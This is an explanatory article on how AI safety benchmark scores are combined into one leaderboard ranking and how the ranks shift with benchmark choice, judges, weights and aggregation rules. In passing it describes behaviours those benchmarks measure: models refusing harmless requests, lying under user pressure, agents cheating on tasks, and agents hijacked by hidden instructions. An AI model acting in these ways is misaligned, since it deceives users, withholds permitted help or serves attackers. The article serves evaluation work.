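# Combining many AI safety benchmarks into one model ranking, and how far the ranks depend on which benchmarks are included

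## What a combined safety ranking is

A combined safety ranking orders AI models from safest to least safe, using a single score for each model that the compilers calculate from several separate tests. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and the rankings usually appear as leaderboards on public web pages. People want these rankings because they have to choose between models that the separate tests rank differently. For example, one model might refuse almost every request for help with a weapon but lie when a user presses it to, while another does the reverse. The order depends on which tests the compilers include, so dropping a test can move a model from second place to first even though the model hasn't changed.

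A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring procedure that gives each model a score. The benchmarks included in a combined ranking are its sources. The combining rule is the formula that turns the scores from these sources into either a single number for each model, called the combined score, or an order of the models. The simplest combining rule is the average.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and distinguishes them from capability tests. A capability test measures how well a model does something, while a safety benchmark measures its potential to cause harm, which requires a judgement about what counts as harm and how bad it is. In the paper's example, GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may reasonably be judged less safe, because GPT-2 could not have produced a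 usable weapon design. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass-fail rate. Most safety scores are therefore percentages, but they are harder to combine than they look because they count very different things.

### Kinds of safety score

The most familiar safety measure is the share of harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, that a model refuses. A harder version adds jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks meant to get round a model's safety training. The two versions can rank models differently even when the requests are the same. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project, compared nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without text from an automated attack. GPT-4 Turbo ranked third on the plain requests, with a score of 0.898, and sixth under attack, with 0.602.

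If safety were measured by refusals alone, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Compilers of rankings therefore also count the share of harmless requests that a model answers. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. A common example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" a computer process and gets a lecture about violence. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a combined index on 1 December 2026, gives this problem as its reason for scoring models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type.

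The MASK benchmark tests honesty under pressure, meaning how easily a user can push a model into giving answers that are deliberately false, not just mistaken. A model could refuse every request about weapons and still score badly on it.

Another kind of benchmark uses agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, often with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and testers look for unsafe acts. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its November 2026 reports put GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. Agent benchmarks also vary a good deal among themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that R-Judge has a model read stored records of agents' behaviour and judge whether they are unsafe, so a good score shows that the model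 can recognise danger but doesn't show that it avoids danger when it acts. The same study compared R-Judge with two other agent benchmarks on the same 18 models, and each of the three ranked the models differently.

The scores also differ in whether higher or lower is better. On Gray Swan's cheating test, lower is better. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, introduced the Risk Index in late 2025. The index averages six tests, including MASK and a count of harmful acts in text adventure games, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 33.6. The Kaiyom leaderboard runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Without knowing the scales, a reader can't tell that 33.6 on the Risk Index and 0.98 on Kaiyom are both very good results for their lists.

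A benchmark also needs a way to decide whether each response counts as safe. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions. For free text, benchmarks usually use a judge, which is another model or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). Two test runs can share a benchmark's name but use different judges. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry for that benchmark, the original evaluation wraps its requests in 16 attack methods and uses its own classifier as judge, while the version on the Stanford leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses another judge. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

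### Where the combined ranking came from

By early 2024 there were many safety benchmarks, but developers rarely used the same ones. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, counted 102 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and February 2024 (a later version, covering up to the end of 2024, lists 144). They also read the release publications of 31 leading models. Seven reported no safety tests. The rest used only 12 open datasets between them, and 7 of those 12 appeared in just one publication each. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, appeared in 16 publications, and no other dataset appeared in more than five. Thirteen releases used undisclosed private data, and three of those reported no other safety tests. Two models' release publications would therefore often have had only TruthfulQA in common.

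Kaiyom and colleagues cited those figures as a reason for building their leaderboard. They picked five benchmarks, ran all five on the same 24 models and published the results:

- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on social bias.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that nearly anyone would call harmful.
- HarmBench, in their version, has 321 harmful requests.
- AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attacks from people and programs trying to draw out harmful replies.
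- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, so it tests refusal and over-refusal together.

The team averaged the five scores into one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. Every model now had a score on every test, so no comparisons were missing, but the ranking depended on the team's judgement about which five benchmarks to include. The team sensibly chose each one to cover a distinct risk, but there was no agreed list to start from, and others had chosen quite differently. Röttger and colleagues looked at seven popular test suites and found 20 open safety datasets in them, 14 of which were each in only one suite.

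Developers' own reporting has not improved much since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tabulated which of nine shared safety and responsibility benchmarks the developers of leading models report results on, and most results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Developers do test their models internally, as Stanford HAI notes, but rarely in ways that let outsiders compare the results. So readers still depend on third parties to run the benchmarks and combine the scores.

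On the Stanford leaderboard, most models released in 2024 and 2025 have combined scores between 0.90 and 0.98. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum. When scores are this close together, a change of one or two hundredths can move a model past several others.

### An invented example

The example below uses four invented models and five invented benchmarks, and is small enough to work through by hand. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

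| Model | R: harmful requests refused | J: refused under adversarial prompts | G: agent tasks without an unsafe act | H: harmless requests answered | T: honest answers under pressure | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 90 | 70 | 75 | 50 | 76.8 |
| B | 97 | 70 | 65 | 95 | 80 | 81.4 |
| C | 95 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 75 | 74.0 |
| D | 90 | 40 | 80 | 70 | 45 | 65.0 |

The plain average ranks the models B, A, C, D. Model A is the strictest and the best at refusing harmful requests, with or without adversarial prompts, but it also refuses a quarter of harmless requests and answers truthfully under pressure only half the time. B is less strict and far more honest. C resembles B but has lower scores throughout. D ranks last on everything except agent tasks, where it ranks first.

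### What can move a rank

The ranking can change even when the models stay the same, if testers change which benchmarks they include, how the judge decides, or how many questions they ask.

The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks first. If the compilers leave out T, the honesty test, the averages become 83.5 for A, 81.75 for B, 73.75 for C and 70.0 for D, and A now ranks as the safest model. The compilers may have a good reason for leaving T out, perhaps because they regard honesty as a separate subject from safety, but the top rank still changes.

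Judging can do the same. Suppose half of the replies that lose A marks on T are evasions, in which the model changes the subject without stating anything false. A judge that accepts evasion as honest would raise A's score on T from 50 to 75 and its average to 81.8. If B never evades, its average stays at 81.4, just below A's. Both readings of "honest" are plausible. Judges can also fail to give a grade at all. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on the HarmBench replies of DBRX, a weaker model, it graded only 72.8% of them. It failed on the rest mostly because it refused to grade harmful text, and they chose two other models as judges.

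The number of questions matters because a benchmark is a sample. A different set of harmful requests in the same style would have given each model a slightly different score. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score that is a share p of n questions. With 100 questions on R, the size of SimpleSafetyTests, A has one failure and B has three. The standard error of the gap between them is about 2 points (treating their answers as independent), as large as the gap itself, so the gap is very weak evidence of a real difference. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.2 points and the same gap would be strong evidence. The average has the same problem. If all five benchmarks had 100 questions each, the 2.8-point gap between A and C would have a standard error of 2.5, which leaves roughly one chance in eight that C really belongs ahead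 of A. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmark scores are typically published without any such margin of error.

In practice the three causes occur together. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under varying combinations of benchmark and scorer, with rank 13 the safest. Gemma-2-IT always ranked between 11 and 13, and two models altered to remove their refusals always ranked between 1 and 4. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 varied much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. This is roughly what one would expect, since a small change in scores can reorder models that score similarly, but it's unfortunate for buyers, who are more likely to be choosing between two middling models than between the best and the worst.

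### Measuring agreement between rankings

To say how far an order has moved one needs a measure of agreement. For two rankings the usual one is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same model ahead:

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

Tau runs from 1, when two orders are the same, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Four models make six pairs. In the example, R gives the order A, B, C, D and H gives B, C, A, D. They disagree about A and B and about A and C, and agree on the other four pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. R and J give the same order, so their tau is 1. G and H agree only that B beats C, so their tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. In this example, the models that are safest as agents are largely the ones that refuse harmless requests.

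Tau counts every pair equally, regardless of its position in the ranking. The order by plain average (B, A, C, D) differs from the order on R by one pair, for a tau of 0.67. That pair decides first place, but swapping the bottom two models instead would have given the same tau. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 different wordings of the instructions to the judge and found high agreement, with a mean tau of 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so on average any two wordings disagreed about less than one pair. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, and the reversals were among the four models in between.

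For more than two rankings at once there is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It works from rank sums. Give each model its rank on each benchmark and add them up: if the benchmarks agree, one model collects all the firsts and another all the lasts, and the sums spread far apart. If they don't agree, the sums bunch together. With m benchmarks, n models and S as the sum of squared distances between the rank sums and their mean,

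W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

In the example, A ranks 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on the five benchmarks, for a rank sum of 10. The rank sums for B, C and D are 9, 14 and 17. The mean rank sum is 12.5, and the squared distances from it are 6.25, 12.25, 2.25 and 20.25, which add up to S = 41. W is therefore 12 × 41 / (25 × 60), or 0.33. Without G, the benchmark on which D comes first, W would be 0.70, so G alone accounts for much of the disagreement.

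A W of 0.33 shows less agreement than it may seem to, because random rankings also agree somewhat by luck. Their average W is 1/m, where m is the number of benchmarks, so five benchmarks would average 0.20. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports the best-known real figure, a W of 0.10 for twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, where random rankings would average 0.25. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, was by far the easiest model to hijack on InjecAgent, which hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. Attacks on it succeeded at a rate of 0.42, yet it had one of the lowest rates of misaligned behaviour on ODCV-Bench, 0.16. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because the team used 50 tasks per model on the benchmarks it ran itself, so a gap of 0.02 between two models is a single task.

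## Scales, weights and overlapping benchmarks

The plain average in the example gives each of the five benchmarks a weight of 20%, but a benchmark's influence on the ranking also depends on how far apart the models score on it and how closely it agrees with the other benchmarks. People who rank countries and universities have dealt with this problem for decades. Their standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). A composite indicator combines several statistics into a single number, as a combined safety score does.

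### Putting scores on one scale

Normalisation means rescaling scores from different benchmarks so that compilers can combine them. The first step is to make a higher score mean a safer model on every benchmark. If a benchmark reports a failure rate of x percent, the matching safety score is 100 − x, so Gray Swan's cheating rates of 0.8% and 18.6% become 99.2 and 81.4. This loses no information, but it can affect the result of the next step. For example, one method in the handbook divides every score by the leader's. If the leader cheats in 0.8% of runs and another model in 1.6%, dividing the failure rates gives the second model 2, which makes it look twice as bad as the leader. Dividing the safety scores gives it 0.99, which makes the two look almost equal. OECD illustrates the same problem with an invented index of temperature and humidity, which rises from one year to the next in Celsius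 but falls in Fahrenheit.

The three commonest ways of rescaling are:

- min-max score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)
- standard score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation
- rank = 1 for the best model, 2 for the next, and so on

Min-max scaling gives the best model on each benchmark 1 and the worst 0. In the example, B gets 0.78 on R, 0.60 on J, 0.50 on G and 1 on both H and T, for an average of 0.78. Standard scores show how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average model. Here are the combined results for all four models, with equal weights throughout:

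| Model | Plain average | Min-max | Standard score | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.8 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| B | 81.4 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| C | 74.0 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 2.8 |
| D | 65.0 | 0.20 | −0.81 | 3.4 |

The order is B, A, C, D every time, but that is partly luck. Min-max scaling divides each benchmark's scores by their range and subtracts a constant, which can't affect the order because it is the same for every model. An equal-weight average of min-max scores therefore orders the models as a weighted average of the raw scores would, with weights proportional to 1/range. In the example, those weights are 48% for R, 17% for H, 14% for G, 12% for T and 9% for J. Standard scores also weight the benchmarks, in proportion to 1/standard deviation.

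These weights are also odd, because min-max scaling gives by far the largest one to R, the nearly saturated benchmark on which all the models score between 90 and 99. The 2-point gap between A and B on R counts for as much as 11 points on J, even though a 2-point gap on a test of 100 questions could easily be due to chance. The OECD notes that min-max scaling can widen small differences like this.

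All three methods also discard the absolute level of the scores, so a reader can no longer tell whether the worst model refused 90% of harmful requests or 9%. Ranks discard the size of the gaps as well, so A's 20-point lead over B on J counts the same as its 2-point lead on R. But extreme scores don't distort ranks, while they can distort the other two methods.

All three methods make a model's score depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose the compilers add a fifth model, E, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* included three such models among its 13. E scores 0 on R and J, 100 on H, and 60 on G and T. It comes last, as it should, but it widens the range of scores from 9 points to 99 on R and from 50 to 90 on J, which shrinks A's advantages over C on those two tests. On min-max scores C now has 0.63 and A has 0.60,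 so C moves up to second place. Standard scores also put C ahead, by less than 0.01. Adding E doesn't change the plain average of A or C.

One remedy in the handbook is to keep using the minimum and maximum from a base year, although later scores may then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Plain percentages already have fixed limits of 0 and 100, which is a good argument for not rescaling them. The OECD says that rescaling can do more harm than good when all the indicators are in the same unit, and gives the example of an index made up entirely of percentages of firms that use some technology. This is harder to apply to safety scores, because the percentage of requests refused and the percentage of agent tasks completed safely are not really in the same unit, even though both are written as percentages.

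### Nominal and effective weight

The nominal weight of a benchmark is the number that the compilers put in the formula. Its effective weight is how much it actually influences the result. A standard definition comes from psychometrics, the study of mental tests, where Stanley and Wang proposed it in 1968. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give it in this form:

effective weight of benchmark i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, y) / var(y)

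Here wᵢ is the nominal weight, xᵢ the models' scores on the benchmark, y their combined scores, var the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and cov the covariance, which is positive when two sets of scores rise and fall together. Because y is the weighted sum of the xᵢ, the effective weights always add up to 1. Writing out the covariance, with sᵢ for the standard deviation of benchmark i and rᵢⱼ for its correlation with benchmark j, splits the effective weight in two:

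effective weight = [wᵢ²sᵢ² + wᵢsᵢ × (sum over the other benchmarks of wⱼrᵢⱼsⱼ)] / var(y)

The first term comes from the benchmark's own spread and the second from its agreement with the others. For J in the plain average, w is 0.2, s² is 325 and var(y) is 35.8, so the first term is 0.04 × 325 / 35.8, or 36%. The second term is 10%, for a total of 46%. For R, the two terms are 1% and 9%. So J has between four and five times the influence of R, although both have a nominal weight of 20%. The table gives the effective weights for all five benchmarks, before and after rescaling.

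| Benchmark | Range of scores | Effective weight, plain average | After min-max scaling | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9 | 10% | 31% | 34% |
| J | 50 | 46% | 26% | 30% |
| G | 30 | −17% | −17% | −17% |
| H | 25 | 26% | 30% | 27% |
| T | 35 | 35% | 30% | 25% |

A cruder check on the plain average leads to the same conclusion. The order stays B, A, C, D if the compilers remove R, but A drops to third if they remove J.

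G has a negative effective weight because the models that do well on it mostly do badly on the combined score. D is the clearest case, ranking first on G and last overall. A higher score on G still raises a model's average despite the negative weight, but the other four benchmarks together affect the ranking more than G does, so the final order is roughly the opposite of the order on agent safety.

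Paruolo and his co-authors dislike that effective weights can be negative, since a negative number can't be a share. They prefer to measure the share of the combined score's variance that would disappear, on average, if one variable were held fixed. When the variable has a straight-line relationship with the combined score, this share is the squared correlation between them. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, their squared correlation with the overall score is 0.78, against 0.016 for each of the others. Standardising the variables makes their variances equal, but correlations between them can still make their importance unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each is about three times as important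 as publications.

However, the squared correlation can overstate the importance of a benchmark that agrees with another. In the safety example it is 0.78 for R and 0.59 for J, so the saturated benchmark looks more important. R's figure is high because R agrees with J, whose much larger spread causes most of the variation in the combined score. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, separate a variable's own influence from the influence it appears to have through correlation with the others. They predict each variable from all the others, keep only the part that the others fail to predict, and measure how much of the combined score that part explains. Four models are too few for this method, but it could work on a leaderboard with dozens of models and a handful of benchmarks.

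In real indices, nominal and effective weights often differ greatly. Paruolo and colleagues found that a 2008 university ranking gave the ratio of teachers to students a nominal weight of 20%, but the ratio had 9% of the measured influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave four indicators nominal weights from 11% to 33%, but their influence was about equal because they were so strongly correlated that each ranked the countries in nearly the same way. Becker and colleagues found that international peace and security had 1.7% of the influence in the Good Country Index, which weights its seven components equally. Like G, this component correlated negatively with the others.

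Safety leaderboards show signs of the same thing. SimpleSafetyTests carries a fifth of the nominal weight on the leaderboard built by Kaiyom and colleagues, but Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry, *SimpleSafetyTests*, marks it as saturated, so it can do little to separate the models. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* scores agents on customer-service tasks and combines a harm score with a compliance score. The top three agents' harm scores range from 0.21 to 0.50, yet their combined scores are all 0.96 or 0.97. The published figures fit a formula that multiplies the two scores' shortfalls together. If that is the formula, a poor harm score makes little difference to any agent with good compliance.

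Working backwards from the intended influence to choose nominal weights often fails. Paruolo and colleagues tried it on five indices, and four of them would have needed negative weights, so that doing better on some indicator would lower a country's score. Becker and colleagues had the same problem with the Resource Governance Index, which covers oil, gas and mining in 58 countries. One of its four components was supposed to have 40% of the influence but had 30%. With only positive weights allowed, the best they could do was to put almost all the weight on that component, which raised its influence to 37% and moved South Africa down 31 places. Two strongly correlated benchmarks will have similar influence almost regardless of the weights compilers give them.

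### Three reweightings

If the compilers of the example add two more tests of adversarial prompts, and the four models score on both exactly as they did on J, A's average rises to 80.6 and B's falls to 78.1, so A now ranks first. The formula still gives all seven benchmarks equal weight. With only one extra test, B would still lead by 79.5 to 79.0. This is double counting, because the property that J measures now has three-sevenths of the nominal weight. It can happen unintentionally, since compilers tend to use the benchmarks that exist, and some kinds of risk have many more benchmarks than others.

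The usual solution is to group similar benchmarks into domains, average the scores within each domain, and then average the domain scores. R and J both measure refusal of harmful requests, so the compilers might treat them as one domain and G, H and T as three separate domains. B stays first with 80.9, but A drops to third with 72.4, behind C with 73.1, because A's two best results, on R and J, now count as one.

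The third change is to the weight of a single benchmark. Let T, the honesty test, have weight w, with the other four sharing the rest equally. A leads B by 1.75 points on the average of those four and trails by 30 on T, so A's overall lead is 1.75(1 − w) − 30w. This is positive when w is below 1.75/31.75, or 5.5%. B therefore ranks first whenever honesty gets at least 6% of the total weight, which makes its first place fairly robust to the choice of w. Leaving T out, which put A first earlier, is the same as setting w to zero.

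These results also depend on the scale. On min-max scores, B still leads with the two extra copies of J, by 0.73 to 0.72, and without T, by less than 0.003. Only the domain grouping has the same effect as before. Anyone who reports that the ranking is robust to changes in weight should therefore say which scale they used.

### Ways to set the weights

Most composite indicators use equal weights. According to the OECD, this can disguise the lack of any real basis for the weights, and equal weighting is still a choice of weights. The best argument for equal weights is that they are easy to check and hard to manipulate in favour of a particular model. Compilers can also test whether the choice of weights affects the results. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) scores systems that answer questions from company documents on eight measures, each weighted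 between 10% and 20% to match the company's tolerance for risk. Switching to equal weights did not change the ranking on long questions, and overall scores typically moved by less than 3%. This is mildly encouraging, but the original weights were already close to equal.

Equal weighting also requires choosing what to weight equally, such as benchmarks or questions. Kaiyom's leaderboard gives each benchmark the same weight, so each of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests counts as much as 390 prompts in AnthropicRedTeam. Giving every question the same weight would be worse, because BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would make up 99% of the total. The handbook discusses a related idea, giving more weight to statistically reliable data, but objects that this favours whatever is easiest to measure.

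Weighting domains equally keeps a subject from counting more just because it has many benchmarks, but it is hard to decide where one domain ends and another begins. Putting R and J together moved C above A. But H, which counts the harmless requests a model answers, is also about refusal, and XSTest tests both whether models refuse unsafe requests and whether they answer safe ones. If R, J and H form a single domain, A goes back above C, by 69.3 to 68.9. Real benchmarks are even harder to sort because many cover several subjects. Kaiyom and colleagues, for example, list violence among the risks covered by HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. Domains are still an improvement because compilers have to say what they think safety consists of, which gives critics something definite to disagree with.

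The most direct way to set weights is to ask experts. In budget allocation, each expert divides a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the indicators. The OECD recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because dividing points among more is too taxing. A more serious problem is that experts usually think they are rating importance, whereas the weights in a weighted average determine how much gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, one more point on J makes up for one point lost on T, whether or not anyone would accept that trade. It would probably be better to ask experts how much honesty they would give up for a given gain in resistance to jailbreaks.

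The compilers of a ranking can also take their weights from an outside body. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* publishes two scores from the same five tests. One is a plain average of the share of attacks that succeed. The other takes its weights from a list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models, published by OWASP, a software security group. The top risk is worth 10 points and the last is worth 1, and each test gets the points for every risk it falls under. Insecure code falls under three risks and gets 18 points, bias falls under two and gets 17, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fall under one and get 10. Using outside weights stops compilers from choosing weights to suit a favourite. But here it makes help with weapons of mass destruction count for little more than half as much as insecure code, mainly because of how the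 list divides up its categories, and OWASP probably didn't intend that.

Weighting by severity of harm addresses this directly, since a failure should count more when the harm is worse. The common objection is that severity ratings are arbitrary. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. There is some evidence that people and models at least agree on which harms are worse. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of physical hazards for robots and similar agents, had two language models rate hazards from 1 to 10, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94. Human judges who were shown 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels agreed with the ratings in 93.3% of cases.

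A weighted average requires agreement on how much worse one harm is than another, not only on their order. *MME-Safety* (2026) rates harms from 0 to 10 and puts everything lethal or catastrophic between 7 and 10, so a single death and a catastrophe can differ by at most 3 points. If these ratings were used directly as weights, preventing a catastrophe would count less than one and a half times as much as preventing a single death.

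Risk also depends on how often a harm comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, which refused between 81% and 98% of requests in four categories. By their formula, about one query in 90,000 would be an answered self-harm request, and about one in 110 would be an answered sexual request. (Their table appears to have swapped the results for sexual content and violence.) Categories with similar refusal rates can therefore differ greatly in exposure. But weights based on frequency alone would give almost no weight to rare requests for help with mass killing, so they also need to account for severity. Records of ordinary conversations are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker would ask for.

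Finally, compilers can derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Compilers then don't have to argue over the weights, but the OECD explains that such weights correct for overlap and don't measure importance. It adds that the method gives little weight to any indicator that is weakly correlated with the rest. In the example that would be G, the only benchmark of what the models do as agents.

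A more lenient method, called benefit of the doubt, gives each country or model the weights that suit it best. It is appealing because nobody can blame the weights for a poor result. Without limits on the weights, A could be scored only on J, B only on T and D only on G, and all three would tie for first. C would come last, since B beats it on every test. The ranking would be of little use to a buyer, because one of the models tied for first has the lowest average.

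The OECD accepts that there is no objective way to set weights but argues that an index can still be valid if the whole process is open. This seems right, but openness should cover effective weights as well as nominal ones. A leaderboard could easily print both, since it can calculate the effective weights without any data beyond the scores it already has.

### Finding duplicates

To avoid double counting, compilers need to know which benchmarks duplicate each other. The usual method is benchmark agreement testing, which measures how well two benchmarks' scores for the same set of models agree, using either Kendall's tau, which compares the orders, or Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) studied the method on more than 40 benchmarks, mostly of capability, and found that the measured agreement depends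 heavily on details that researchers often choose without much thought.

One of those details is the benchmark used for comparison. AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with one popular benchmark of general quality and 0.57 with another. The number of models also matters. The tau between two well-known chatbot benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models sampled. Agreement was lower among models close together in the ranking than among models whose quality varied widely, so two benchmarks can look like duplicates across a whole leaderboard and still rank the top five differently. Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than tau for the same data, so a researcher who counts anything above 0.8 as "high agreement" will find it much more often with Pearson.

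Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random, and comparing each benchmark with an aggregate of many others. To build the aggregate they average each model's win rates, meaning the share of other models it beats on each benchmark. They also replace the fixed cut-off with a relative one. They calculate the agreement of many benchmarks with the aggregate, then express the agreement of the benchmark in question as a standard score within that group:

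z = (its agreement − mean agreement) / standard deviation of agreement

AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard* ranks safety benchmarks instead of models. Each benchmark's score is its z-score against an aggregate, and a benchmark with a z-score above −1 counts as agreeing. The leaderboard uses software from researchers whose recommendations together cut the standard deviation of their agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. The Alliance suggests using the leaderboard to see whether a new benchmark agrees with existing ones, or to find a cheaper or more private substitute for one of them.

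A high z can mean that a benchmark is valid or that it is redundant, since in both cases it agrees with other tests of the same thing. A low z could mean that the benchmark measures something the others miss, or that it is too noisy to agree with other benchmarks or with its own results on a second run. The aggregate is also a weaker guide in safety than in capability, where strong models tend to be strong at most things. If safety benchmarks largely disagree with each other, as in the study of agent benchmarks with a W of 0.10, agreeing with their average doesn't mean much.

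Category labels are no more reliable than correlations for identifying overlapping benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compared scores for ten categories of harm across several benchmarks. If the labels meant the same thing everywhere, scores for the same harm in different benchmarks should agree more closely than scores for different harms within one benchmark. They did so in only four of the ten categories. Two benchmarks that are both labeled as testing for violence may therefore not be duplicates.

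The handbook gives the example of an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. These could be the same thing measured twice, or two separate steps in adopting a technology that each deserve full weight. The high correlation doesn't show which, so the OECD concludes that compilers have to look at what the indicators mean as well as at the statistics.

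In the invented table, R and J rank the four models identically and have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, which fits the idea that both measure refusal. But H and T also rank the models identically, and their correlation is higher, at 0.997. H counts harmless requests answered and T counts honest answers under pressure, and there's no obvious reason why a model good at one should be good at the other. With only four models, two unrelated tests will give the same order one time in 24, and five benchmarks make ten pairs, so a coincidence is quite likely. A compiler who went by correlation alone would remove H or T before R or J. That choice affects which model ranks first, since removing H leaves B in first place, by 78.0 to 77.3, while removing T, as before, puts A first.

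## Rules for combining scores, and what to do with missing results

The compilers need a rule for combining the scores, whichever benchmarks they keep. The table shows the results of applying seven rules to the invented example, with equal weights and no rescaling.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 76.8 | 81.4 | 74.0 | 65.0 | B, A, C, D |
| Median | 75 | 80 | 75 | 70 | B, A and C tied, D |
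| Worst score | 50 | 65 | 50 | 40 | B, A and C tied, D |
| Distance from the ideal (lower is better) | 64.2 | 50.6 | 69.6 | 89.6 | B, A, C, D |
| Mean win rate | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B, A, C, D |
| Pairwise majority (models beaten) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Bradley-Terry strength | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0 | B, A, C, D |

Six of the seven rules rank B first, and all seven rank D last. But the rules make different assumptions about the scores, and those differences matter more when the models have closer scores or the list of models changes.

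### Compensation

The arithmetic mean is easy to check, and the order of any two models depends only on their own scores. Its main weakness as a safety measure is that a high score on one benchmark makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. A ranks above C despite scoring 25 points lower on honesty benchmark T, mostly because it leads by 30 points on J. A's score on T could fall from 50 to 36 before C caught up.

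Letting a high score offset a low one is often reasonable for capability, since a buyer may well accept weaker French for stronger mathematics. It is harder to defend for safety, because a model's refusal to help with a bomb does not help a user it deceives. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an early proposal to use voting rules for benchmarks, adds that averaging treats all metrics as if they were the same kind of quantity.

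The median is the middle score. One extreme score can't change it much, but this makes it a poor safety measure, because A's median would still be 75 if its honesty score were zero. It also produces ties, as between A and C here.

Ranking models by their worst score prevents high scores from making up for a low one. This suits cases where a single failing is enough to cause serious harm. But each model's rank then depends on one score, and B's worst score is on agent tasks, A's is on honesty and D's is on adversarial prompts. The rule therefore needs comparable scales even more than the mean does. If one benchmark were much harder than the rest, it would decide the whole ranking.

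A compromise is to measure how far a model is from an ideal point, such as 100 on every benchmark:

distance = √((100 − x₁)² + (100 − x₂)² + … + (100 − xₘ)²)

Squaring makes large shortfalls count for more. A's 50-point shortfall on T is 43% of its total shortfall, but 61% after squaring. C overtakes A when A's honesty score falls below about 43 under this rule, below 36 under the mean, and below 50 under the worst-score rule. Powers higher than 2 bring the result closer to the worst-score rule, and a power of 1 gives the same order as the mean. No power is obviously correct, so the compilers have to decide how far high scores can make up for low ones.

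### Rules that use only ranks

Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. B beats two of the other three models on R and J, one on G, and all three on H and T, so its mean win rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.73. The Borda count, an election rule from 1781, gives a model one point for each model ranked below it on each benchmark. B gets 11 points, A 10, C 6 and D 3. When there are no ties within a benchmark, mean win rate, the Borda count and the sum of ranks all produce the same order.

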